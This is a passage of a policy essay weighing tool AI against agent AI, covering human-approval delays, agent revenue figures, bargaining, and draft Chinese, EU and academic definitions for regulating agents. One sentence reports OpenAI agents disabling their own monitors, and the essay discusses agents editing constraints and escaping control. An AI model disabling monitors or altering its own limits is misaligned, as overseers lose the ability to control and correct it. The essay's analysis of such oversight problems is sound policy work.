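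A more direct test would start with two copies of the same language model. Researchers would train one on contextualised data with the Scientist AI objective and the other with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing power for each. They would then compare the two models' forecasts and their performance on long tasks with the same surrounding software. Bengio and colleagues suggest the Scientist AI half of this experiment as a way to get evidence before anyone pays to train a predictor from scratch.

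Money is less of an obstacle than it was. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). In July 2026, it announced that NVIDIA would donate computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale (LawZero statement, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million (LawZero press release, 2026). Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in the same year, which would leave very little time to develop the products further.

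The first of these products is supposed to be a guardrail that checks the actions of agents such as Claude and Gemini and blocks those that look too harmful. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, it is a safety technology for agents, not a substitute for them. It could be valuable even if the predictor never matches an agent's abilities, since judging a proposed action may be easier than coming up with one. But a reliable guardrail would also give customers a reason to trust agents with more work, which could increase the demand that supporters of tool AI hope to reduce.

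## The economic pressure toward agents

Customers already pay for agents, and Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect customers to keep preferring agents to tools. An agent is worth more because it doesn't have to wait for a person. It also becomes more capable because it can choose which data to learn from, how much computing power to use on a problem and which experiments to run.

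If Branwen is right only about speed, a company that sticks to tools loses time but can still have excellent tools. If he is also right about capability, its tools will fall behind other people's agents at prediction and analysis. That would be much more damaging to the case for tool AI, which assumes that AI can be powerful without being agentic.

### How much a person slows an agent

The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and the software's part becomes k times faster, then

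overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

However large k gets, the speed-up never exceeds 1/h. In Branwen's example, a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half of the delay in each decision, so the program can never run more than twice as fast. That limit is unacceptable to a firm whose profits depend on microseconds.

Office work is slower, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a model takes 10 minutes to do a task with 200 actions, and a person takes 30 seconds to check each action. The table gives the total time in minutes for this model and for one ten times as fast.

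| What the person approves | Model needs 10 minutes | Model needs 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| The riskiest 5% of actions | 15 | 6 |
| Every action | 110 | 101 |

Approving everything takes 11 times as long as approving nothing with the slower model, and 101 times as long with the faster one. It takes 100 minutes of the person's time with either model, but it looks more wasteful as models improve. Approving only the riskiest 5% avoids most of the delay.

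The example also shows which actions are worth checking. If the person's time costs $60 an hour, each approval costs 50 cents. Suppose the person catches half of the bad actions. Checking an action that could lose $1,000 is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.1%, but for an action that could lose $10, the chance has to be above 10%. So it makes sense to check payments and deletions and to let the agent open web pages by itself.

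OpenAI sells roughly this arrangement. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that OpenAI's Dots agents keep working after the user leaves but ask for approval before sensitive actions. This arrangement depends on software recognising which actions are sensitive, and any it misses go ahead without approval. It also assumes that somebody is there to answer. If the user takes 20 minutes to notice each request, ten separate requests add more than three hours to the job.

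### Whether the person improves the result

The delay might be worth it if the person's check improved the work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together.

Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups relative to how much results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

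| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choices between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI system spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69%, so they rejected more correct AI answers than incorrect ones. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro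 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how tool AI is supposed to work. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Chess followed the same pattern over a longer period. Branwen recounts that grandmasters playing with computers at first chose most moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from its suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the human partners' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

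These results count against having people routinely approve a strong AI's work, but they have limits. The experiments predate all current models, and they measured average performance, whereas approving an agent's actions is mainly meant to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowers average quality but prevents one ruinous payment may be worth having. Only three of the experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to show that this arrangement works.

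Newer evidence from medicine is more favourable. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors and AI systems made for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups were significantly more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because doctors and AI systems made different kinds of mistakes that cancelled each other out.

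If three judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 78% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but only 70% if they all make the same errors. This suggests that people add more by giving their own opinion than by vetoing the machine's answer. Giving an opinion takes longer than clicking "approve", though, so it is best suited to decisions that are few and important.

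### What customers pay for

The clearest figures on demand come from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, summarizes its product descriptions. Claude Code plans, writes and tests software. Claude Cowork reads files and works in other applications for office staff, and people adopted it faster than Claude Code at the same stage. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat assistant, so users can move from a question to a long task in the same conversation without having to decide to buy an agent.

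Anthropic's revenue has grown extremely fast. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported annualized sales of more than $2.5 billion for Claude Code, over twice the rate at the start of the year. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园, 2026) reports in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* that the whole company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. About 80% of that came from usage-based charges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. Neither company-wide total separates agent revenue from chat revenue.

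One comparison in the prospectus comes closer to measuring a premium. In the third quarter, business users on the Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. According to GeekPark, the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much, which would be at most about $1,500 a month.

The gap is large, but it exaggerates the value of agency. It compares an average with the heaviest users, and programmers with everyone else. Some people in the lower-spending group may also use Cowork, which is an agent. Customers also pay for computing, so a high bill partly reflects how much of it an agent uses. Still, the figures show that many companies consider coding agents worth far more than a chat subscription, and that other office workers haven't yet spent nearly as much.

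Consumers are trying agents too. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in August (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). They may not all use it regularly, and their number is small compared with the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps every day. Mark Zuckerberg still expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than those apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

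It is less clear whether consumer agents make money. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots were so demanding to run that OpenAI first offered them only on a $100 plan. It extended them to the $20 plan after it began sending tasks to cheaper models. OpenAI says one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. The company still reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, so the low price may reflect competition with Meta more than the cost of running agents.

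The length of the jobs may matter more than the revenue. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem for the second time worked for 28.7 hours. If each had taken only one action a minute, they would have taken about 1.7 million actions, and approving them at 30 seconds each would have taken one person roughly seven working years. Approving just the riskiest 5% would have taken more than four months. At this scale, people can only check the results or have other software do the checking.

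### Whether choosing makes a system more capable

Branwen's argument about capability begins with the observation that some data are much more informative than others. Suppose an engineer wants to find the load at which a shelf breaks, to the nearest kilogram, and knows only that it is below 1,024 kg. A program that chooses each test can start at 512 kg and halve the remaining range every time, so it needs ten tests. Picking the loads at random would probably take a thousand tests or more.

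*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* extends this idea to almost every part of building and using a neural network. A network can focus on the informative parts of an image, spend longer on hard questions, or request photographs of the animals it confuses. Another program can choose the network's settings and design. In some tasks, acting may be the only practical way to get useful data. Random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grip, so a program trained only on them would have no examples of success. A program that controls the arm can try the grip it rates most likely to work and improve from there.

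Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer, and so act as a tool, so having more options can't make it worse. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. It leaves out the harm from mistakes made while learning and any risk that the agent will use its options badly.

Much of this is compatible with tool AI, however. Concentrating on part of an image or adjusting a training setting is an action only in a very broad sense. It adds almost nothing to a system's affordances, because it doesn't let the system send an email or spend money. Protein-structure predictors choose what to concentrate on and are still nearly pure tools.

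The engineer can also carry out the ten shelf tests by hand, following the program's suggestions. Relying on a person adds little delay when experiments are few and slow, as most laboratory experiments are. Learning to control a robot arm or play a game, however, takes millions of attempts, too many to do by hand. Those attempts can often take place in a simulation with no outside connection, but this training rewards results, so it makes the program more goal-directed even when it adds no affordances.

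### What reinforcement learning adds

Branwen's best example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves in human games. It then improved from professional level to well beyond any human by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never appear in human games.

Language models are a harder case, because conversation and office work have no score as clear as winning a game. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised one model's score from 15.6% to 71% on a set of difficult competition math problems. A few months later, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned how much of such a gain is new ability. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning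 did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems with many. The training seemed to make models find right answers more often without widening the range of problems they could solve.

If a pretrained model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises the success rate from 5% to 80% therefore doesn't enable the model to solve a new problem, but it removes the need to search through 100 answers for a correct one.

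For an agent, that reliability is most of what matters, because its steps depend on each other. If a job has 50 steps and an error in any of them ruins it, the chance of success is

- about 8% if each step is right 95% of the time
- about 61% at 99%
- about 95% at 99.9%

So a study can find that reinforcement learning adds few new abilities while a customer finds that it turns a useless product into a useful one. The two studies from 2025 also used models that are now old and mostly tested problems with short, checkable answers, so they don't show what training on jobs lasting days can add. AlphaGo suggests that such training could add a lot wherever a model can practise endlessly against a reliable score.

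This only partly supports Branwen's argument. Reinforcement learning clearly makes models better at acting, but the evidence that acting improves their understanding is strong for games and mixed for language.

### A large predictor with a small agent attached

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that most of an agent's intelligence comes from the part that isn't an agent. His *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) compares a pretrained model to a forklift, which has no goals of its own but lets its driver lift more than the world's strongest woman. Similarly, a person or another program can use a predictor's intelligence.

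His main reason is that a model can't learn from rewards at the scale it learns from text. The trillions of words it trains on already exist, but no developer could let it take trillions of actions and wait each time to see what happened. Barak estimates that pretraining used 99.9% of the computing behind a system such as GPT-3.5, and that the training that made it a chatbot was a light "adapter".

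Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful, and he says that tools alone may not bring the same economic benefits. One commenter on his post objects that competition will push people to turn predictors into agents, and that training a network on varied and difficult tasks tends to produce understanding and agency together.

The 99.9% figure is probably out of date, since developers have moved much more of their computing into reinforcement learning. A share of computing is also a poor guide to a share of value, as the 50-step job shows. But Barak is right that a tool built on a large pretrained model keeps most of its knowledge, so a country that gave up agents would still have intelligent software. However, because an adapter takes little computing to train, people could also break the restriction with little computing.

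Narrow predictors can be scientifically and commercially valuable without much agency. Two developers of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga, mostly from advertising, which depends on predicting what each person will look at or click on.

Advertising is only a partial example, though, because the software displays the advertisement it has chosen without human approval. Branwen also notes that YouTube moved from predicting the next video a person would watch to using reinforcement learning to choose recommendations. The pressure he describes can affect narrow systems too, when their predictions feed directly into an action that somebody wants to improve.

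### AI as adviser

Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, wants companies to build advisers instead of agents. An adviser gives people recommendations suited to their situation and lets them choose. In the Gulf Times op-ed *Two Models for Agentic AI*, he argues that making one's own decisions is valuable and, like Brynjolfsson, fears that automation will concentrate wealth, but his most original argument is about bargaining.

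Suppose a company values a part at $100 and a supplier can make it for $60. If two people negotiate, they might settle on $80, and each side gains $20. Most people don't push much harder, because they care about their reputation or lack the nerve. A company could instead send an agent that is known never to pay more than $61. The supplier then has to accept a gain of $1 or get nothing. With these invented prices, the possible results are:

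| | Supplier negotiates in person | Supplier's agent insists on $99 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer negotiates in person | Each gains $20 | Buyer gains $1, supplier $39 |
| Buyer's agent insists on $61 | Buyer gains $39, supplier $1 | No sale, and neither gains anything |

This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Acemoglu warns that if everyone has an agent that never gives way, many negotiations will fail. An AI adviser might also recommend refusing to give way, but a person would still decide whether to do so.

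Owners could tell their agents to compromise, and a company that keeps losing sales has a good reason to do so. The case for advisers also has a weakness. In the table, the buyer earns an extra $19 by switching to an agent while the supplier still negotiates in person. Even if everyone would be better off with advisers, each company has a reason to be the first to give them up. Customers' choices alone therefore won't produce the world Acemoglu wants.

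He has not changed his mind as AI has improved. In August 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that models were making real advances in coding, science and mathematics, and that anyone who still dismissed them had their "head in the sand". But in a remark quoted by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, he calls selling agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition". That looks wrong so far as a prediction about sales for software, though revenue figures can't refute it as a claim about what is good for workers.

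### The cost of errors

An agent's mistakes take effect before anyone has reviewed them. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. The software's speed made it valuable but also made the loss large. Branwen finds the loss unsurprising, because a profitable high-speed trading firm can't keep many people in the loop, so people are slow to understand what has gone wrong.

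Anthropic warns investors about smaller versions of the problem. Rijo's list of reasons a business might hold back includes confidently wrong answers, changing limits on use, and the withdrawal of older models that a company has built its work around. Someone reads a tool's wrong answer at least once before it does harm, although the hotel-review experiment suggests that the reader won't always catch the error.

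Errors reduce the economic advantage of agents most when nobody can undo them. A bad change to a program does little harm if automatic tests reject it, and programmers can restore the previous version. A payment to a fraudster or a leaked medical record is much harder to reverse. Errors may also harm someone other than the agent's owner. If an agent saves its owner $5 but has a 1% chance of costing a stranger $1,000, using it causes a net loss of $5 on average, but the owner still gains unless liability rules make them pay for the damage.

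### Where agency pays

Agency is most valuable when human involvement would cause much of the delay, software can check the result, and errors are easy to reverse. The ratings in the table are judgements about how these conditions apply to some common kinds of work.

| Work | Premium on agency | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed trading, defence against automated cyberattacks | Very large | A person can't react in time |
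| Writing and repairing software | Large | Many steps, with automatic tests and easy reversal |
| Shopping, bookings and email | Moderate | It saves minutes, but involves money and private data |
| Diagnosis and major business decisions | Small, sometimes negative | Few decisions, costly errors, and people add a different view |
| Running a clinical trial | Small | Patients and biology set the pace |

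In the last case, Amdahl's law favours tools. If a drug trial takes 60 months and people need 2 months to analyse the results with a good tool, an agent that did the analysis instantly would shorten the process by only about 3%. Supporters of tool AI can therefore expect to keep much of the medical benefit they promise. Using tools instead of agents would sacrifice more in laboratory research that robots can run day and night.

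Companies compete hardest where agents have a large advantage over tools. AI research is one such area, because much of it consists of writing and testing software. A company that used only tools for this research would fall behind in developing its next model as well as in sales. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also reports that Anthropic won't slow the frontier by itself and thinks the whole industry would have to slow down together.

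Companies do sometimes accept a delay. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, then launched Dots on its existing model less than a day later. So OpenAI was willing to delay a more capable model, but not the product it was launching to compete with Meta's agent.

If only one company requires approval for the riskiest 5% of actions, its service takes 15 minutes while a rival's takes 10, and it may lose customers. A rule that applied to every competitor would remove that disadvantage, because customers would wait the extra five minutes whichever company they chose. A rule that required approval for every action would lengthen the wait from 10 minutes to 110, which would give customers a strong reason to look for a foreign or illegal alternative.

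States have no common authority to impose such a rule, and in war the advantage of autonomy can be a matter of survival. A drone that waits for a human decision is useless once the enemy jams its radio link. Branwen describes the American military as sliding toward autonomous weapons despite its assurances that people would stay in control. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

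Acemoglu's bargaining problem applies here too, with far worse results when neither side gives way. A government might want its own weapons to respond instantly, but it has good reason to fear its enemy's weapons doing the same. That shared fear gives rivals a motive to limit autonomous weapons together, particularly those that could start or escalate a war. They have much less reason to limit agents that write software or do research, because each side can gain a great deal from them and nobody expects them to cause a crash within minutes.

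## Where a law could draw the line

Any agreement between companies or states to limit agents needs a definition that an inspector can apply to a particular product. Researchers and governments have proposed definitions based on how far ahead a system plans, how much control its user gives up, and how human it seems.

A definition can go wrong by covering harmless systems or by missing the ones it was written for. Of the seven systems compared earlier, the clearest targets for a slowdown are the language model running in a loop and the team of coding agents, because they combine agency with persistence. The definition should exclude the chess engine, the protein predictor, the pretrained language model and the self-driving car. It should also exclude the companion chatbot, unless the aim is to prevent social harm.

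### Planning over the long term

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an outright ban on some long-term planning agents (LTPAs): "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs." Bengio is one of the five co-authors.

They worry about loss of control, and argue that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. Good behaviour proves little if the agent has no real opportunity to escape, and a test that gives it one is itself dangerous.

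A ban based on this argument has to apply before the system exists, so it depends on how the developer intends to train the system. Cohen and colleagues would add mandatory reporting and controls on production. Developers know whether they are rewarding a model for long-term results, and they keep records that an inspector could read.

Deciding what counts as long-term is difficult. Some reinforcement-learning programs multiply the value of a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. An inspector could work out the planning horizon from that factor, but only in steps, and a step might last a millisecond or a day. A developer can also drop the factor and score only the final result, which makes the horizon as long as the job.

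Even a clear limit on training would not limit use. An agent trained on one-hour jobs can work for weeks if its scaffold keeps restarting it with notes on what remains to be done.

The time limit also affects which products the ban covers. A one-hour limit would cover ordinary coding assistants, while a one-month limit would exclude a team that works for several days. A companion chatbot trained on whether users still subscribe after a year would exceed both limits. Only the requirement that a system be "sufficiently capable" would exempt it, and the law would need to define a threshold for that too.

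The main attraction of this definition is that it targets the property that makes people fear losing control of AI. It would not cover a predictor such as Scientist AI, whose developers never reward it for the effects of its answers.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre wants to stop systems that combine three properties at or above the level of the most capable people: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In March 2025 he described existing systems as lacking at least one of these properties. That description is harder to apply to agents that work for days on large software projects.

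A law that covered only systems high in autonomy, generality and intelligence would leave out a lot of useful technology. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a protein predictor is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. A law that covered systems high in any one of these properties would include both.

The same requirement gives developers an easy way to avoid the law, because they need to lower only one of the three properties. Generality and intelligence depend mostly on a model's weights, which are expensive to change, but autonomy is often a setting. Suppose a law covers systems that score at least 8 out of 10 on each property, and a company's agent scores 9 on all three. The company could take the agent outside the law by adding an approval button that lowers its autonomy to 7, without changing anything else.

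If people read what they approve, an approval button keeps them involved in important decisions, as Aguirre wants. If they click through 50 requests in a minute, the system is as autonomous as before, but the law no longer covers it. A regulator would therefore have to check how people use the button, as well as whether the product has one.

Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine the three properties, protection from that liability for weaker and more controllable ones, and regulation in tiers instead of a single yes-or-no test. Tiers reduce the reward for staying just below a line, but somebody still has to measure each property. A model can be far above human level at mathematics and below it at recognising objects in a photograph, so a law would have to state which tasks count towards intelligence and how to combine them.

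### How much control the user gives up

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would draw the line based on the program around the model. They describe five levels of control that users can hand over, and argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more.

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
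| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which prepared function to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs |

People still decide which functions exist at the fourth level, but not at the fifth. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to avoid the fifth level, which they define as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints".

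An engineer can usually tell a product's level by reading its code, without having to decide whether it has goals or how intelligent it is. Levels apply to products, not models, so the same model could be at the first level in a program that summarises letters and at the fifth in a coding agent.

However, the levels measure who controls the program, not how much harm it can do. A homework tool that writes and runs five lines of code to draw a graph appears to belong at the top of the table, while an agent with a ready-made function for transferring any amount of money is one level lower.

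The words "beyond predefined constraints" would exclude the homework tool if it ran in a closed environment. They might also exclude the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, since Anthropic kept them in sandboxes. That may be the right result, but the law would then depend mostly on which constraints were good enough. A constraint shouldn't count if the agent can edit it, because the agent might disable it, as the OpenAI agents did with their monitors.

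Several other researchers have proposed scales of this kind, and Mitchell and colleagues say there is no consensus on the details. *Position* (2025) would base regulation on sequences of autonomous actions. One way to apply this would be to count how many actions an agent takes between human checks. An agent that asked for approval of the riskiest 5% of its actions would stop about once every 20.

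A count of actions is easier to verify than a judgement about autonomy, but it depends on how an action is defined. If an agent writes a script that sends 5,000 emails and then runs it, a log could record one action or 5,000. Counting effects outside the system, such as messages sent, files deleted and dollars spent, would be harder to manipulate.

### Humanlike manner: China's companion rules

China has gone furthest in regulating AI that seems human. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

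China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services apply to services for the public in China that simulate a person's personality traits, ways of thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research as exclusions, as long as they don't involve such interaction.

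Providers must tell users they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly. Providers may not flatter users into emotional dependence or manipulate them into decisions that harm their interests. If a user appears to be in danger of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

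A provider must also file a safety assessment before launching such a service and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check for the assessment before listing the app. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, but regulators can order a provider to stop the service.

The agency had published a draft in December 2025. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes that draft, which differs from the final rules in several ways.

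| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any service that simulates human traits and engages in emotional interaction | Only ongoing emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| Suicide and self-harm | A person must take over the conversation | The provider must intervene and alert a contact |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent from each user | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
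| Minors | A guardian must agree to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives at all, and a guardian's consent for other humanlike services if the child is under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance and risk warnings instead of a ban |

The change in scope has the most effect on where the line falls. Nearly any chatbot can respond to a user's feelings when asked, so the draft could have covered almost all of them. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, calls persistence the key distinction. A single conversation with a customer-service bot is outside the rules, while long-term companionship is the main target.

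"Emotional interaction" is still vague. Singer and Sheehan report that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing has proposed a technical test, which a system would meet if it satisfied any two of three criteria: it can actively recognise emotions, the result affects its output, and it replies in a structured, empathetic style. An airline's refund bot that detects anger and softens its replies would qualify, so the test also needs the final measures' requirement that the interaction be ongoing. A companion with an affectionate script but no emotion detector might meet only the style criterion and so fall outside the test.

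董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, suggest looking at the relationship instead. They consider whether the interaction continues over time, adapts to one particular user, goes beyond a task into comfort or companionship, and has a relationship as its main purpose, but they don't require all four. These factors describe companionship better than an emotion detector does, but the last one lets a company defend itself by describing its product as a study assistant.

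Companies responded by removing the most obvious companions. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users in March, and Qwen, with about 166 million, shut down their customised characters around the day the rules took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. All three kept their general assistants. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, and some parents were relieved.

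The removals affected how the products relate to people but not how well they plan or act. The scope of the measures does not depend on whether a system pursues goals, uses other software or works without supervision. The required safety assessment covers matters such as training data, users in crisis, time spent on the service and the protection of minors, but has no specific item on planning ability.

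An agent that runs a company's purchasing for a month, remembers every supplier, negotiates prices and pays the bills is a work assistant, and the measures don't cover it if it writes in dry business language. They do cover a chatbot that can only talk if it acts as an affectionate partner. The purchasing agent could also be covered if its makers gave it a warm personality and staff began to confide in it every evening. The makers could reverse this by removing the warmth, without changing what the agent can do.

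This is a reasonable design for a law against emotional dependence. It also gives Suleyman part of what he wants, since the reminders interrupt the illusion of a human companion. But the measures don't forbid a chatbot from claiming to have feelings. 段 and colleagues say the rules target manipulation through simulated emotion, not emotional expression or a humanlike image as such. The measures even encourage companionship services for older people. So they would do very little for someone who wants to slow humanlike AI because of the risk of losing control.

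### Official definitions of agents

Chinese regulators cover agency in a separate document. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issued *Implementation Opinions* on agents, a policy framework that sets out what later rules and standards should do. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation. The *Opinions* define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

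This definition covers agency and, through the word "memory", persistence, but it doesn't mention self-modelling. It also sets no minimum level for any of the five abilities, so a self-driving car could qualify as easily as a team of coding agents.

The breadth does less harm than it would in a ban, because the government wants more agents. The opinions support research on task planning and long-term memory, two of the abilities that a slowdown would restrict. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. The official answering the questions also said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

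The opinions divide decisions into those that only the user may make (for the trip to Lisbon, perhaps setting the budget), those that need the user's authorisation (paying for the flight) and those the agent may make alone (comparing prices). Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision. The opinions don't specify which decisions belong in which group, leaving that to later rules.

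Obligations depend on the setting. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require registration, testing and recalls. Oversight of entertainment and ordinary office work will rely more on self-assessment and industry rules. A bank's loan agent could face much stricter rules than an office agent built on the same model. This approach suits ordinary accidents but doesn't address the fear of losing control of AI, because an office agent with broad permissions could cause serious trouble in a supposedly low-risk setting.

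Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider such fears overstated, because people can shut an agent down and impose hard limits on its computing power, spending and permissions. That is a good argument for writing those limits into law, but it doesn't show that the limits will hold if the agent can change them.

More specific measures have followed. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on a unified identity system for agents in June. Such a system would help investigators find out whose agent did something, whatever definition a later law uses. In November, 财经网's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) reported that Tencent, Alibaba and other companies had helped write a voluntary code. Its eight commitments include better security and protection for users, but also faster adoption of agents across industry.

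The European Union's AI Act treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a protein predictor and an agent with a bank account, because it is meant to separate AI from ordinary software, not agents from tools.

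The Act's rules for high-risk systems also require human oversight in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. But a system counts as high-risk mainly because of its purpose, such as selecting job applicants, so a tool that only ranks applicants can face stricter requirements than an agent that books travel on its own for a week.

Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026) describes legal scholar Larry Catá Backer's comparison of 13 laws, policies and guidelines. Backer finds that the documents share words such as "autonomy" and "oversight" but use them in sharply different ways. In Backer's reading, the EU is mainly protecting fundamental rights, while China is pursuing development directed by the party and state. Two governments could therefore sign a treaty on "autonomous agents" and then regulate very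 different things.

### The definitions compared

The table applies each definition to the seven systems. "Outside" means the definition rightly excludes a system, given the aim of slowing the looped model and the coding team. The ratings are judgements, since no court has applied most of these definitions.

| System | Long-term planner | High autonomy, generality and intelligence | Fully autonomous agent | China's humanlike services | China's agents | EU's AI systems |
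|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Wrongly covered |
| Protein-structure predictor | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Wrongly covered |
| Pretrained language model | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside, but covered as a model |
| The same model called in a loop | Unclear | Missed | Covered only if it runs its own code freely | Missed | Covered | Covered |
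| Companion chatbot with memory | Outside | Outside | Outside | Wrongly covered, unless the aim is to prevent social harm | Unclear | Wrongly covered |
| Self-driving car | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Wrongly covered | Wrongly covered |
| Team of coding agents | Covered if days count as long-term | Covered if skilled enough | Missed if its sandbox counts as a constraint | Missed | Covered | Covered |

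China's definition of agents is the only one that covers both targets without also covering most of the harmless systems. It does so because it has no threshold, but that would make it a poor basis for a ban, since it would cover both a program that remembers a user's preferences and adjusts the heating and a team of agents that can rewrite a bank's software.

The planning and three-property definitions rarely misclassify harmless systems, but whether they cover the coding team depends on a number nobody has agreed on. The chess engine is a close case under the planning definition because it pursues a win many moves ahead, and only the words "sufficiently capable" exclude it. It is unclear how to classify the looped model because its weights come from predicting text, while its long-term plan comes from a prompt and a file of notes.

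The companion rules are almost the opposite of what slowing agents would require, since they miss both targets and cover a system that can only talk. The EU's column looks worse than it is, because a system can meet the Act's basic definition and still face few obligations. The column shows only that this definition can't separate tools from agents.

### Selling the parts separately

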